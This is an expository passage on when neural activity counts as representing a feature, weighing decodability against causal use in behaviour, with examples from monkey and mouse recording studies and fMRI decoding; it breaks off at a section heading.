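# When neural activity represents a feature: causal use in behaviour and decodability across the brain

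## What it means to say that brain activity represents something

Neuroscientists explain much of what animals do by saying that activity in the animals' brains represents things, such as the tilt of an edge or the animal's position in a room. A representation is a state inside the animal that stands for something, usually something outside it. The idea is central to neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, but neither field has an agreed account of when the word applies. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, note that neuroscientists use the term constantly but report great uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for it. The most common evidence comes from decoding, in which researchers record neural activity and show that a statistical procedure called a decoder can estimate some feature of the world from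 the recording. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether decoding a feature is enough to show that the activity represents it, or whether the activity must also help to produce the animal's behaviour.

An experiment with monkeys illustrates the disagreement. Siegel, Buschman and Miller (2015), in *Cortical information flow during flexible sensorimotor decisions*, trained two monkeys to judge either whether a field of coloured dots was moving up or down or whether the dots were red or green. A cue at the start of each trial indicated which judgement to make, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes left or right. Excluding stimuli on the boundary between categories, the monkeys were right on 94% of the motion trials and 89% of the colour trials. During the task, the experimenters recorded from up to 108 electrodes at once in six regions of the cortex, and over many days they collected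 activity from 2,694 sites.

The direction of the dots affected activity in all six regions. The middle temporal area (MT), a part of visual cortex in which many neurons respond selectively to motion, carried the most information about direction and carried it earliest. The information was also present in two visual areas better known for colour and shape, a parietal area, the prefrontal cortex, and the frontal eye fields, which help to control eye movements. The information was about as strong on trials where the monkey was judging colour, when the direction of the dots did not affect the right answer.

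Which of these regions represent the direction depends on what "represent" means. One could say that all six do, since direction affects them all. One could also say that only MT does, or only the regions whose activity contributed to the monkey's answer, which might be fewer on colour trials.

### Vehicle, content and correspondence

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here a pattern of firing in some population of neurons. The content is what the vehicle represents, for instance that the dots are moving up. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with a machine that adds. Two of the machine's physical states jointly cause a third, and under a suitable interpretation the first two stand for 2 and 3 and the third stands for 5. The physical states are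 the vehicles and do all the causing, while the numbers are their contents. A representation therefore has its effects through its vehicle, and anyone who thinks content helps explain behaviour has to say how it could.

Egan also requires that a state with content have some condition under which it represents accurately. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (2024) uses a standard example, the honeybee's dance. A dance that signals nectar 250 metres away, towards the sun, is correct if there is nectar at that spot and incorrect if there is none. Suppose the dots drift upwards, but a monkey's MT shows the pattern that usually accompanies downward motion, and the monkey answers "down". It is natural to say that the activity misrepresented the dots. Egan lists allowing for such errors among the widely accepted requirements on a theory of content.

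Many theories of why a vehicle has one content and not another begin with a correspondence, a systematic relation between neural states and values of the feature. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, discusses two sorts. The first is correlation. For example, a higher firing rate in certain neurons of the primary visual cortex makes it more probable that a horizontal line is in view. The second is a match of structure, as when the distances between marks on a map correspond to the distances between places on the ground. For the moving dots, a match of structure would mean that neighbouring directions evoke similar patterns of activity and opposite directions evoke very different ones.

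Both sorts are easy to find. As Shea points out, any internal state correlates with many conditions in the world, and some structure-preserving mapping exists between almost any set of states and set of things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of heart rate, which carries information about excitement because a person's heart beats faster when they are excited or anxious. If carrying information were enough for representation, heart rate would represent excitement, and green leaves would represent the sunlight that fell on them in the past. Representation would also run in both directions, since excitement carries information about heart rate, but few people would say that a person's excitement represents their pulse.

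Error is also hard to explain in terms of correlation. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things that are on the right, so the visual system seems to be misrepresenting where they are. Yet the wearer's visual states still vary with the positions of objects as reliably as those of a person without the glasses. Both people's states carry the same amount of information, so that amount can't be used to tell which states are mistaken.

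The permissive usage is still legitimate. Baker and colleagues treat it as one of several concepts of representation that suit different kinds of research. It is common in machine learning, where it lets researchers compare a network's internal states without first deciding which of them count as representations. It seems too loose only to someone who expects "the brain represents motion" to mean more than "heart rate represents excitement" does.

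### What a decoder measures

Decoding detects correlations, the first sort of correspondence. Suppose an experimenter counts the spikes that each of 100 neurons fires on several hundred trials, half with dots moving up and half with dots moving down. The experimenter sets some trials aside and fits a decoder to the rest, the training trials. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's spike count by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "up" if the total passes a threshold and "down" otherwise. Fitting means finding the weights and threshold that give the most correct outputs on the training trials. The experimenter then applies the decoder, unchanged, to the trials set aside.

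Testing the decoder on held-back trials guards against overfitting. With 100 adjustable weights, the decoder can fit noise in the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that accuracy on the training trials can be high even when the activity contains no information about the stimulus. That noise does not recur on new trials, so if the decoder reliably beats chance on the held-back trials, the activity and the direction are statistically related.

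Chance is 50% in this example only because the two directions are equally common. If the dots had moved up on 90% of trials, a procedure that always output "up" would be right 90% of the time without using any neural data.

What successful decoding shows also depends on how the test trials differ from the training trials. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should succeed on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs, even recordings from the retina, because any two distinct images produce distinct patterns there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs in general, the experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on.

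Information theory gives a measure of what the decoder is exploiting. Write s for the feature and r for the neural response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s before anyone looks at the response:

H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible values of s. The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once r is known. The mutual information between the two is the reduction:

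I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response to a feature as the fraction by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the feature, I(s;r)/H(s). It ranges from 0, when the response is uninformative, to 1, when one could infer the feature from the response without error.

In the simplest case, s is up or down with equal probability and r is high or low firing in a single neuron. The uncertainty about s before the neuron responds, H(s), is therefore 1 bit. If firing is high on 90% of upward trials and low on 90% of downward trials, then after a high response "up" has a probability of 0.9 and "down" a probability of 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and it is the same after a low response. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the sensitivity is 0.53.

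If the firing matched the direction on only 60% of trials, the sensitivity would fall to about 0.03, meaning the neuron's response would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty about the direction. A decoder reading that neuron would still be right 60% of the time, which is detectably better than chance over enough trials. Dividing by H(s) matters when there are more than two directions. With eight equally likely directions, H(s) is 3 bits, so a response carrying 0.53 bits about them would have a sensitivity of only 0.18.

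Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate sensitivity from how well a decoder performs. Pohl and colleagues show that such an estimate is a lower bound. A linear decoder misses nonlinear relations, and any decoder does worse with too little data, so a failure to decode a feature does not establish that the information is absent. Comparisons between regions need some care for the same reason. Siegel and colleagues recorded from 1,020 sites in prefrontal cortex and 57 in inferior temporal cortex, so a decoder given all the sites in each region would have had far more data from prefrontal cortex.

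Siegel and colleagues calculated the share of trial-to-trial variation in each site's spiking that was explained by the direction of the dots, rather than using a decoder. Where that share is above zero, activity depends on direction, so a suitable decoder with enough trials would beat chance. The share was above zero in all six regions.

### What makes a state a representation, and what counts as evidence

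Sensitivity is a relation between s and r, and it does not depend on what happens after r in the rest of the brain or in the animal's behaviour. Whether that is a gap depends on which of two questions one is asking, and people who argue about decoding often conflate them. The constitutive question is what makes a neural state a representation. The evidential question is what gives a researcher good reason to think that it is one. Decoding might be good evidence of representation without being what makes a state a representation, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without being what makes someone infected.

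On some views, neural activity represents whatever can be decoded from it. *Readout Representation* (2025), for example, defines what a neural state represents as what some readout procedure can recover from it, whether or not that procedure plays a part in behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Douglas instead hold that a pattern of activity represents information if it has the function of conveying that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. On their definition, decoding shows that the information is present, but not whether anything downstream uses it.

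Many working scientists combine the two considerations in what *Representation biases* (2025) describes as a pragmatic position. On this view, activity counts as a representation insofar as researchers can consistently decode the expected information from it and can change the system's behaviour in the expected way by intervening on it. Pohl and colleagues address only the evidence for claims about representation. They count downstream use as one of four relevant kinds of finding, and they say explicitly that their framework is not meant to settle what a representation is.

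A demand for a causal role can also be a claim about evidence or about what representation is. If it is about evidence, it means that researchers should stimulate or silence neurons as well as record from them. The claim about what representation is goes further, because it implies that activity without the right causal role is not a representation, however well a decoder performs on it. Egan reports two conditions that the philosopher William Ramsey places on theories of representation, and both favour this stronger claim. A representation's content should be causally relevant to what the representation does in cognitive processes, and a theory should not count many things as representations when they plainly are not.

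The constitutive version of the demand is the causal-explanatory criterion, on which a neural state represents a feature only if its correspondence with that feature helps to cause, and so explain, behaviour concerning the feature. A state can affect behaviour without meeting this criterion. Suppose activity in the parietal area made the monkey answer sooner, and would have done so just as much if it were unrelated to the direction of the dots. The activity would affect the monkey's behaviour, but its correspondence with direction would not help to explain that effect. Similarly, heart rate has many effects on the body, but under this criterion it would represent excitement only if its correspondence with excitement helped to explain some behaviour concerning excitement.

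A decoder could read the direction of motion better than chance in all six regions of the monkeys' brains, on both motion and colour trials. A researcher who has relied on decoding alone must either accept that all six regions represent the direction or find another criterion to separate those that do from those that do not. Other studies have also found information about motion in several regions. In *Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025), Ruff, Markman and colleagues could read the direction of motion from both MT and prefrontal cortex while monkeys weighed it against expected rewards. In *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions* (2026), Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues found signals about the category of a motion stimulus in two cortical areas and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure.

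Ranking the regions by sensitivity would put MT at the top, but it would not show how each region contributes to behaviour. A region could carry a lot of information about direction without affecting the monkey's choice, while one that carries little could be essential to it. Ruff and colleagues conclude that being able to decode something from a population of neurons implies little about how that population contributes to behaviour. Someone who defines representation by what a decoder can recover may accept this conclusion, since their definition does not require the neurons to contribute to behaviour.

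## Why one feature can be decoded from many parts of the brain

Siegel and colleagues found information about the direction of the dots in all six cortical regions they recorded from, but they did not examine most of the brain, including everything below the cortex. Experimenters have since recorded from a large share of the mouse brain during a single task. They could decode some features from almost everywhere, and others from only a fifth of areas.

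### How far signals spread in the mouse brain

In the widest of these surveys, 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory trained mice on the same task and pooled their data. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Many of those "neurons" are small groups of neurons whose spikes the software could not separate. The main analyses used 62,857 well-isolated neurons in the 201 areas that had enough of them.

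On each trial, the mouse saw a striped patch on one side of a screen, either left or right. Its task was to steer the patch into the middle, using its front paws to turn a small wheel. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a time-out for a wrong one. The contrast of the patch varied from 100% down to zero, at which point it was invisible and the mouse had to guess. After the first 90 trials, the patch appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely side switched without warning. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials.

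Angelaki and colleagues looked for four kinds of feature: the side the patch appeared on, the mouse's choice, the feedback, and the wheel's movement. They fitted a separate decoder for each area. They also tested single neurons, comparing spike counts between trials that differed in only one of these features. Finally, they pooled the data from all the mice and measured how far apart an area's average activity patterns were on, for example, left-choice and right-choice trials, again holding the other features fixed. The table gives the number of areas, out of 201, in which each analysis found a signal.

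| Feature | Period analysed | Decoder | Single neurons, other features held fixed | Average patterns, other features held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 100 ms after it appeared | 40 (20%) | 19 (9%) | 104 (52%) |
| Choice | 100 ms before the wheel moved | 172 (86%) | 120 (60%) | 115 (57%) |
| Feedback | 200 ms after it arrived | 198 (99%) | 193 (96%) | 200 (over 99%) |
| Wheel speed | from 200 ms before movement to 1 s after | 163 (81%) | – | – |
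| Wheel velocity | the same | 164 (82%) | – | – |

The columns differ partly because the decoders did not control for correlations among the features. If a mouse usually chooses correctly, its choice can usually be predicted from the side of the patch, so a decoder could guess the side from an area that carried only the choice, or the choice from an area that carried only the side. This may explain some of the drop from 172 areas to 120 or 115 when the analysis held the side of the patch fixed, but perhaps not all of it, because tests on single neurons can also miss a weak signal spread over many cells. For the side of the patch, comparing average patterns found more areas than decoding did, probably because averaging over every mouse reveals signals too weak to decode in any one session.

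The signals are found across much of the brain, but few neurons carry them. With the other features held fixed, the activity of only 0.5% of all recorded neurons varied with the side of the patch, and 4% with the upcoming choice. Even in visual cortex, the share responding to the patch was at most about 10%, perhaps because many of the neurons recorded there respond to parts of the visual field where the patch never appeared.

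The same recordings also contain a less obvious signal, related to where the patch was likely to appear. Because the patch favoured one side for dozens of trials, a mouse could form an expectation about where it would appear next. On zero-contrast trials the mice had only this expectation to guide them, and they were right 58.7% of the time, which is better than chance. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) calculated, for each trial, the best possible estimate from the earlier trials of the probability that the patch would appear on the right. They then tried to decode this estimate, which they call the prior, from a half-second of activity that ended shortly before the patch appeared.

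Decoding succeeded in 73 of 242 areas (30.2%), including the first visual relay in the thalamus, primary visual cortex, frontal cortex and motor regions of the hindbrain. About 12 areas would have passed the threshold by chance. A stricter analysis, which added imaging of the cortex in six mice and corrected for the number of areas tested, left 58 areas (24.0%).

A result like this is easy to get by mistake, because two slowly changing series can line up by chance. The prior changes slowly, and recorded activity drifts slowly as probes shift slightly in the tissue during a session. Findling and colleagues guarded against this by generating 1,000 simulated sessions under the same rules as the real one and testing how well they could decode each simulated session's prior from the real neural activity. They counted a session as carrying the prior only if they could decode the real prior better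 than 95% of the simulated ones.

The mice might also have leaned or looked towards the side they expected, in which case activity in some areas would reflect posture or gaze rather than expectation. A decoder given only video of the body could recover the prior in 65 of 171 sessions. So the experimenters subtracted the part of the prior that the video predicted and decoded the remainder from neural activity. Recordings that allowed better decoding of the full prior also tended to allow better decoding of the remainder, with a correlation of 0.89. A similar test using eye position, in the visual thalamus and primary visual cortex, gave a correlation of 0.80. The posture and gaze that the cameras captured therefore can't explain the whole signal.

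Some signals are more localized. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, experimenters recorded 19,893 units across the forebrain while mice performed a different, reward-guided task. They found correlates of the mouse's future choice specifically in the secondary motor cortex, although they also recorded from other frontal areas, the striatum and the hippocampus. How far a signal spreads therefore seems to depend on both the task and the signal.

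### Transmission along pathways

The simplest reason a feature can be decoded from many areas is that areas pass signals to one another. In the International Brain Laboratory's data, activity began to distinguish left from right patches after about 34 milliseconds in the visual relay of the thalamus, 42 in primary visual cortex, and 57 to 78 in two higher visual areas. Several midbrain and hindbrain areas followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. The response rose and quickly fell in the visual areas but built up gradually in the midbrain and hindbrain areas, which also carried information about the choice.

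Transmission obeys a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose that a feature s affects a response r, and that r affects a later response u, with no other route from s to u. Once r is fixed, u tells one nothing further about s. Then, writing I for mutual information as before:

I(s;u) ≤ I(s;r)

The proof takes two lines. The information that r and u jointly carry about s can be split up in either order:

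I(s;r,u) = I(s;r) + I(s;u|r) = I(s;u) + I(s;r|u)

Here I(s;u|r) is the information u adds about s once r is known. This term is zero because s affects u only through r, so I(s;r) equals I(s;u) plus a quantity that cannot be negative. Processing r can therefore preserve or lose information about s, but can't create it.

Visual information about a scene reaches the brain only through the eyes, so no brain area can carry more of it than the output of both retinas does. If a decoder can tell from some region of cortex whether a picture shows a cat, a good enough decoder could do at least as well from the retinas. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that this would not make image classification the retina's primary purpose. If activity represented whatever can be decoded from it, the retinas would represent every visual feature that the cortex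 does.

The theorem concerns the information in the complete response, not what a particular decoder can extract, so decoding accuracy can rise along a pathway even when the amount of information does not. Suppose two spots on a screen are each light or dark at random, and the feature is whether their brightness matches. One retinal cell signals the first spot and another signals the second. Their combined responses determine whether the spots match, but a linear decoder cannot reliably tell, because neither cell's firing on its own makes a match more or less likely. If a later neuron fires only when the spots match, a linear decoder reading that neuron is always right.

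The inequality also assumes that the information has no other route into the brain. On a zero-contrast trial the screen shows nothing, so the retina's activity on that trial contains no information about which side will be rewarded. The mouse's brain does contain some, from earlier trials. Applying the inequality would therefore require counting everything that had come in through the eyes and ears since the session began. Even then, it would not apply to information about the mouse's choice, which arises later, inside the brain.

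Brain regions do more than copy the signals they transmit, and learning can change how far a signal travels. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained mice to watch drifting stripes whose speed fluctuated at random every 50 milliseconds, and to lick a spout when the speed rose and stayed higher. The trial ended if a mouse licked or moved on its running wheel before the change, so the experimenters could study responses to the fluctuations while the mouse was still. They recorded 15,406 units in 51 brain regions across 15 mice.

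Most regions contained neurons that followed the small fluctuations in speed, and they made up 5% to 45% of the neurons in a region. They were absent from the hindbrain nuclei that move the mouth and tongue. In early visual areas, the response to a brief speed-up was also brief. In frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and parts of the midbrain, it lasted several hundred milliseconds, so a second speed-up 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the first produced a larger response than the first. Areas that add up evidence over time would be expected to respond this way. The mice's licking suggested that the animals combined evidence over about a quarter of a second.

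Khilkevich and colleagues also recorded from six mice that had seen the same stripes but received rewards at random, so speed did not predict reward. These mice had neurons responsive to speed in the visual system and parts of the midbrain, but no prominent responses to speed were found in their frontal motor cortex, striatum or cerebellum. The pathways presumably existed in both groups of mice, so anatomy alone does not determine where a feature is decodable. Training on a feature can greatly widen the set of areas that carry it, and most decoding experiments use animals trained on the feature for weeks.

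### Feedback and loops

Signals also travel backwards, from areas late in the visual pathway to early ones. This is a natural explanation for why the prior can be decoded from primary visual cortex and the visual thalamus before anything on the screen has indicated the next patch. Findling and colleagues tested for such signals using Granger causality. They decoded the prior moment by moment in pairs of regions and tested whether its past values in one region improved the prediction of its later values in the other. The predictive links ran in both directions between the cortex and subcortical regions, and some ran from higher areas back to primary visual cortex. Sets of three regions formed closed loops more often than expected by chance.

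Despite its name, Granger causality is a statistical relation. If a third region sends a signal to one area early and to another late, activity in the first area will help predict activity in the second even if the two are not connected. Even so, loops would account for much of what these recordings contain. In a chain of areas, a signal that starts halfway along reaches only the later areas. If some of those areas connect back to the beginning, the signal can eventually reach all of them, and it is then hard to tell where it started.

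Findling and colleagues think the loops support the idea that the whole brain performs a kind of probabilistic inference, with every area combining expectations and evidence. In line with this, 25 of the 40 areas where the side of the patch was decodable also carried the prior. But feedback connections would bring the prior into visual areas even if those areas didn't use it.

### Copies of motor commands and small movements

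Choices and movements can be decoded from far more areas than the side of the patch can. One reason is that motor areas send copies of their commands (efference copies) to other parts of the brain. A sensory area can use such a copy to account for the sensations that the animal's own movement will cause. Glaser and colleagues use efference copies to show why timing is weak evidence of causation. Information about a coming movement could appear in the somatosensory cortex, which deals with touch and body position, before the movement begins. Someone who looked only at the timing might conclude that somatosensory cortex helped produce the movement, when motor cortex produced it and sent a copy.

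Efference copies could explain why the choice was decodable in some of the 172 areas. Angelaki and colleagues analysed only the period before the wheel moved, which rules out sensations caused by turning it but, as they acknowledge, not efference copies. An area could carry information about the choice 100 milliseconds before the movement because it was helping to make the choice, preparing the movement, or receiving a signal about a movement that other areas had already prepared.

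Animals also make movements that the task doesn't require. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, measured how much these movements contribute to neural activity. They analysed recordings of more than 50,000 neurons in 28 mice and video of the face and paws at 300 frames a second. A high or low tone indicated whether the mouse should lick left or right, and the mouse then had to wait 1.2 seconds before licking.

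A decoder given only the video, without neural data, could predict the coming lick during the wait. Wang and colleagues measured its performance as the chance that it would correctly tell a randomly chosen left trial from a randomly chosen right one. This was 0.51 before the tones, no better than guessing. It rose to an average of 0.66 late in the tones and during the wait, and to 0.99 once the mouse was licking. Some mice moved the jaw or a paw more before left licks, others did so before right licks, and others moved in ways that revealed little about the choice. In mice whose movements did differ, a decoder could have used any brain area that merely tracked the position of the jaw to predict the choice before the mouse made it.

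To separate choice from movement, the experimenters picked out trials on which the video decoder got the choice wrong, such as when the mouse fidgeted as it usually did before a left lick but then licked right. Some neurons followed the choice on those trials, some followed the fidgeting, and some followed both. Neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed the fidgeting by 4.8 to 1 in a part of frontal motor cortex already known to be critical for directional licking, by 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain, and by 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Small movements therefore explain some of the spread of choice signals but not all of it, and they explain more in some regions than in others. The camera may have missed some movements, such as those of the hind legs, so these ratios could overstate how much activity reflected the choice alone.

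The video also made it possible to test whether neural activity came before or after movement. If a neuron helps produce a movement, slightly later frames should best predict its activity. If it responds to the movement, slightly earlier frames should. On average, activity in the frontal motor area led movement by 9 milliseconds and activity in somatosensory cortex lagged it by 13 milliseconds, but neurons that led and neurons that lagged were mixed together within each area. Even a lead is ambiguous for the reason Glaser and colleagues give, and Wang and colleagues note that separating the possibilities will require experimental manipulation.

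Movement affects so much of the brain that it can dominate recordings grouped in quite different ways. *Constructing mesoscale functionomics by neural dynamics subspace clustering* describes an experiment in which mice licked, or refrained from licking, in response to sounds, and groups the recorded activity into 15 clusters by function. Spontaneous body movements largely explained the leading component of activity in every cluster.

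### Shared causes and mixed responses

Two areas can also carry the same feature without either sending it to the other, because something else affects both. The retina projects to many brain regions, so a patch on the left can alter activity in several of them in parallel. General states such as arousal also affect many areas at once. If an animal is more alert on one kind of trial than another, a decoder can use that difference to distinguish the trials from activity in almost any area.

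Feedback at the end of a trial could be decoded from activity in 198 of 201 areas, but this activity could have several causes. A reward came with the click of a valve, the arrival of water, and licking at roughly ten licks a second. An error came with half a second of noise. The inferior colliculus, a midbrain area that relays sound, responded most when the noise started and stopped. Elsewhere, activity rose and fell in time with licking. Reward also affects systems such as dopamine, whose connections reach much of the brain. A decoder trained to tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones could succeed by detecting any of these, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy alone. Angelaki and colleagues suspect that movement mattered more than reward itself. They suggest testing this by looking at the same licking movements when the animal no longer values the water, for instance because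 it is no longer thirsty.

Finally, many neurons respond to several features at once, so a feature can be decoded from a population in which no neuron is devoted to it. Suppose the patch contributes +1 or −1 to a neuron's firing, relative to its average rate, depending on its side, and the choice also contributes +1 or −1. One neuron's firing reflects the patch plus the choice, and another's reflects the patch minus the choice. Adding the two neurons' firing leaves only the patch, and subtracting the second from the first leaves only the choice. A linear decoder adds and subtracts firing in this way. With enough neurons and enough different mixtures, it can recover each of many features from one population, even a feature that has only a small effect on any single neuron.

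Mixed responses are common in the recordings. In the trained mice that watched the stripes, many neurons outside the visual system that fired more after a brief speed-up also fired more in the build-up to a lick. The same cells were thus involved in both signalling evidence and preparing an action, and an experimenter could decode either from them. In most areas of the International Brain Laboratory's map, the activity of more than half of the neurons varied with at least one movement of the nose, paws, pupil or tongue. Many features can be decoded from an area whose neurons mix their inputs this much, and those features may reflect what the area is connected to more than what it does.

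### A model with two areas

In a simple model, an area can carry much information about a feature and predict behaviour well without influencing that behaviour. The feature s is up or down with equal probability. Area A matches s on 90% of trials. Area B copies A correctly on 95% of trials, and its copying errors are independent of A's errors. The animal's choice always follows A.

B matches s if A is right and the copy is good, or if A is wrong and a copying error happens to put things right:

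0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

So s is decodable at 90% from A and at 86% from B. A carries 0.53 bits about s and B carries 0.42, consistent with the data processing inequality. B also matches the choice on 95% of trials, because the choice always equals A and B copies A that often. An experimenter who recorded only from B would find that it tracks the stimulus well and predicts the animal's choice almost perfectly, including on trials where the choice is wrong. Yet changing B alone would never change the choice, because B is not on the route from s to the choice.

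One might hope that the area driving the choice would at least stand out as the better of the two. With perfect recordings it does. Now suppose that A is deep in the brain or its neurons are hard to isolate, so that the recording of A shows its true state on only 80% of trials. The recording then matches s on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74% of trials. If the recording of B is still perfect, the order reverses.

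| What the experimenter reads | Matches the feature | Matches the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, recorded perfectly | 90% | 100% |
| B, recorded perfectly | 86% | 95% |
| A, recorded with 80% accuracy | 74% | 80% |

The inert area now scores higher on both measures. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because B can't contain more information about the feature than A does, but it can contain more than a recording of A captures. Decoding from B will be more accurate whenever decoding from the recording of A is less than 95% accurate. Real recordings sample a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, and Angelaki and colleagues warn that well-isolated neurons were much harder to obtain in some regions than in others.

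Controlling for A statistically does not fix the comparison either. If B has no influence of its own, it should make no difference to the choice on trials where A is in the same state. This test works with a perfect recording of A, because whenever A is up, the choice is up regardless of B. It fails with the 80% recording. Among trials on which that recording reads "up", the choice is up 99% of the time when B is up, and only 17% of the time when B is down. B appears to have a large effect only because it is a better guide to A's true state than the recording of A is.

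Better recordings would fix that problem, but they might not fix another. In a hypothetical second brain, B copies A perfectly and the choice follows B, but the recording of B is right on only 95% of trials. The recorded B matches s on 86% of trials and the choice on 95%, and A matches the choice on every trial. Each combination of s, A, B and choice appears in the recordings exactly as often as it does in perfect recordings of the first brain. But in the second brain, changing B changes the choice every time. The experimenter can't tell which brain the recordings came from without independently knowing how accurate they are.

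### Widely used or widely passed on

Unlike the model, real brains have hundreds of areas, including areas that transform signals as well as copy them. But a signal may still be decodable from many areas either because they use it or only because they receive it. Wang and colleagues describe both possibilities for movement signals. An area that guides active sensing, such as sweeping the whiskers over an object, may need information about upcoming muscle activity. But brain areas are so densely connected that keeping every irrelevant signal out of every area might take impractically complicated machinery. It might be simpler for an area to receive the signals but confine them to patterns of activity that do not disturb its own work.

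Khilkevich and colleagues argue that trained mice use speed signals across much of the brain to guide decisions, and that these signals are not just an echo of the visual input. Their evidence is stronger than decoding alone. The signals outside the visual system largely appeared with learning, lasted about as long as the period over which the mice combined evidence, and occurred in neurons that became active earlier than their neighbours before a lick. These findings make a simple echo unlikely, but they come from recordings, and an area like B could show the same pattern. If training caused some areas to integrate evidence and prepare the lick, then other areas receiving their output would also show integrated evidence, only after training and before the lick.

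Findling and colleagues point out that the prior decoded from neural activity predicted the mouse's choices on zero-contrast trials, and that areas with more of the prior predicted them better. This is good evidence that they decoded the mouse's own expectation rather than an accident of the block structure. It is weaker evidence that each of those areas contributed to the choice, since B predicts the choice on 95% of trials.

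Angelaki and colleagues say that their data cannot determine whether the different brain systems make specific contributions to forming and carrying out the decision. Less carefully, they also say that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. The map supports this second claim if "serves" means "carries signals related to", but not if it means "contributes to". Their introduction mentions regions with decision-related activity that experimenters have silenced without much effect on behaviour. Of the 172 areas with a decodable choice, some presumably drive the choice as A does and others only receive it as B does, but the recordings alone do not show how many there are of each.

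## Whether successful decoding shows representation

Many researchers treat successful decoding of a feature from a brain region as good evidence that the region represents the feature. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The dictum is only about evidence, so someone could accept both it and the causal-explanatory criterion, provided they think decodable activity usually meets the criterion.

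Much of the dispute concerns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Each measurement covers a small block of tissue called a voxel. A typical voxel, 3 millimetres on a side, contains about 630,000 neurons, according to Gessell, Geib and De Brigard's *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. An fMRI decoder works like the decoders described earlier, except that its inputs are voxel responses instead of spike counts.

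### The case for the dictum

Researchers who rely on the dictum seldom give their reasons in full, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for them. It has four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from a region's activity, that activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents a feature by its pattern of activity, some procedure can recover the feature from the pattern. Otherwise the pattern would not be a code.
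3. A representation is a state that carries information about a feature in a format suited to guiding the rest of the system.
4. Linear decoders resemble the brain's own way of reading neural activity closely enough that whatever they can extract is probably in such a format.

The argument depends most on its premise about linear decoders, which keeps it from implying that the retina represents cats. Cats and dogs produce retinal patterns so entangled that no weighted sum of retinal signals separates cats in general from dogs in general. Much of what the visual system does is repackage the information the retina supplies. If a linear decoder can use activity in a late visual area to tell new cats from new dogs, much of the repackaging has happened by the time signals reach it.

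Another reason to favour linear decoders is that they do roughly the same arithmetic as a neuron, which adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of its synapses, and fires if the total is high enough. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, define an explicit representation as one that biological neurons can decode in a single step, and many researchers use linear decodability as the criterion for one. They are warier of nonlinear decoders, because a sufficiently powerful one could extract almost any visual feature from an early stage of processing. The decoder might then succeed by performing computations that the brain never does.

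This is a good argument that linear decoding is more informative than a bare correlation. But Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that people who call linearly decodable information "explicit" are tacitly assuming that downstream neurons use it. Linear decodability shows only that a neuron could extract the information if it received input from enough of the population, with suitable weights, not that any neuron does so. In the two-area model above, the feature was easy to read from area B, but the animal's choice did not depend on B.

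### What a linear decoder is free to exploit

Ritchie and colleagues object that fitting a linear decoder can yield any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not downstream neurons compute that sum. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" for this reason. They don't deny that a neuron could do what a linear decoder does.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two voxels. The first responds to the stimulus but is noisy. The second does not respond to the stimulus, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. In the extreme case where the noise is identical, subtracting the second voxel's response from the first's leaves a clean signal:

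(signal + noise) − noise = signal

The decoder therefore gives a large negative weight to a voxel that contains no information about the stimulus. The decoding is genuine, since the two voxels together contain the information. But anyone who took the weights as a map of where the brain represents the stimulus would wrongly include this voxel.

With fMRI, the comparison between decoders and neurons is also loose, because no neuron receives voxel responses as input. Each voxel's response reflects the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of cells, measured indirectly through the blood supply. Even if neurons combine their inputs linearly, a linear decoder of voxels is not doing what they do. The comparison is much better for recordings of single neurons, although a downstream neuron would still need connections to the right cells.

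### How fMRI can decode orientation from V1

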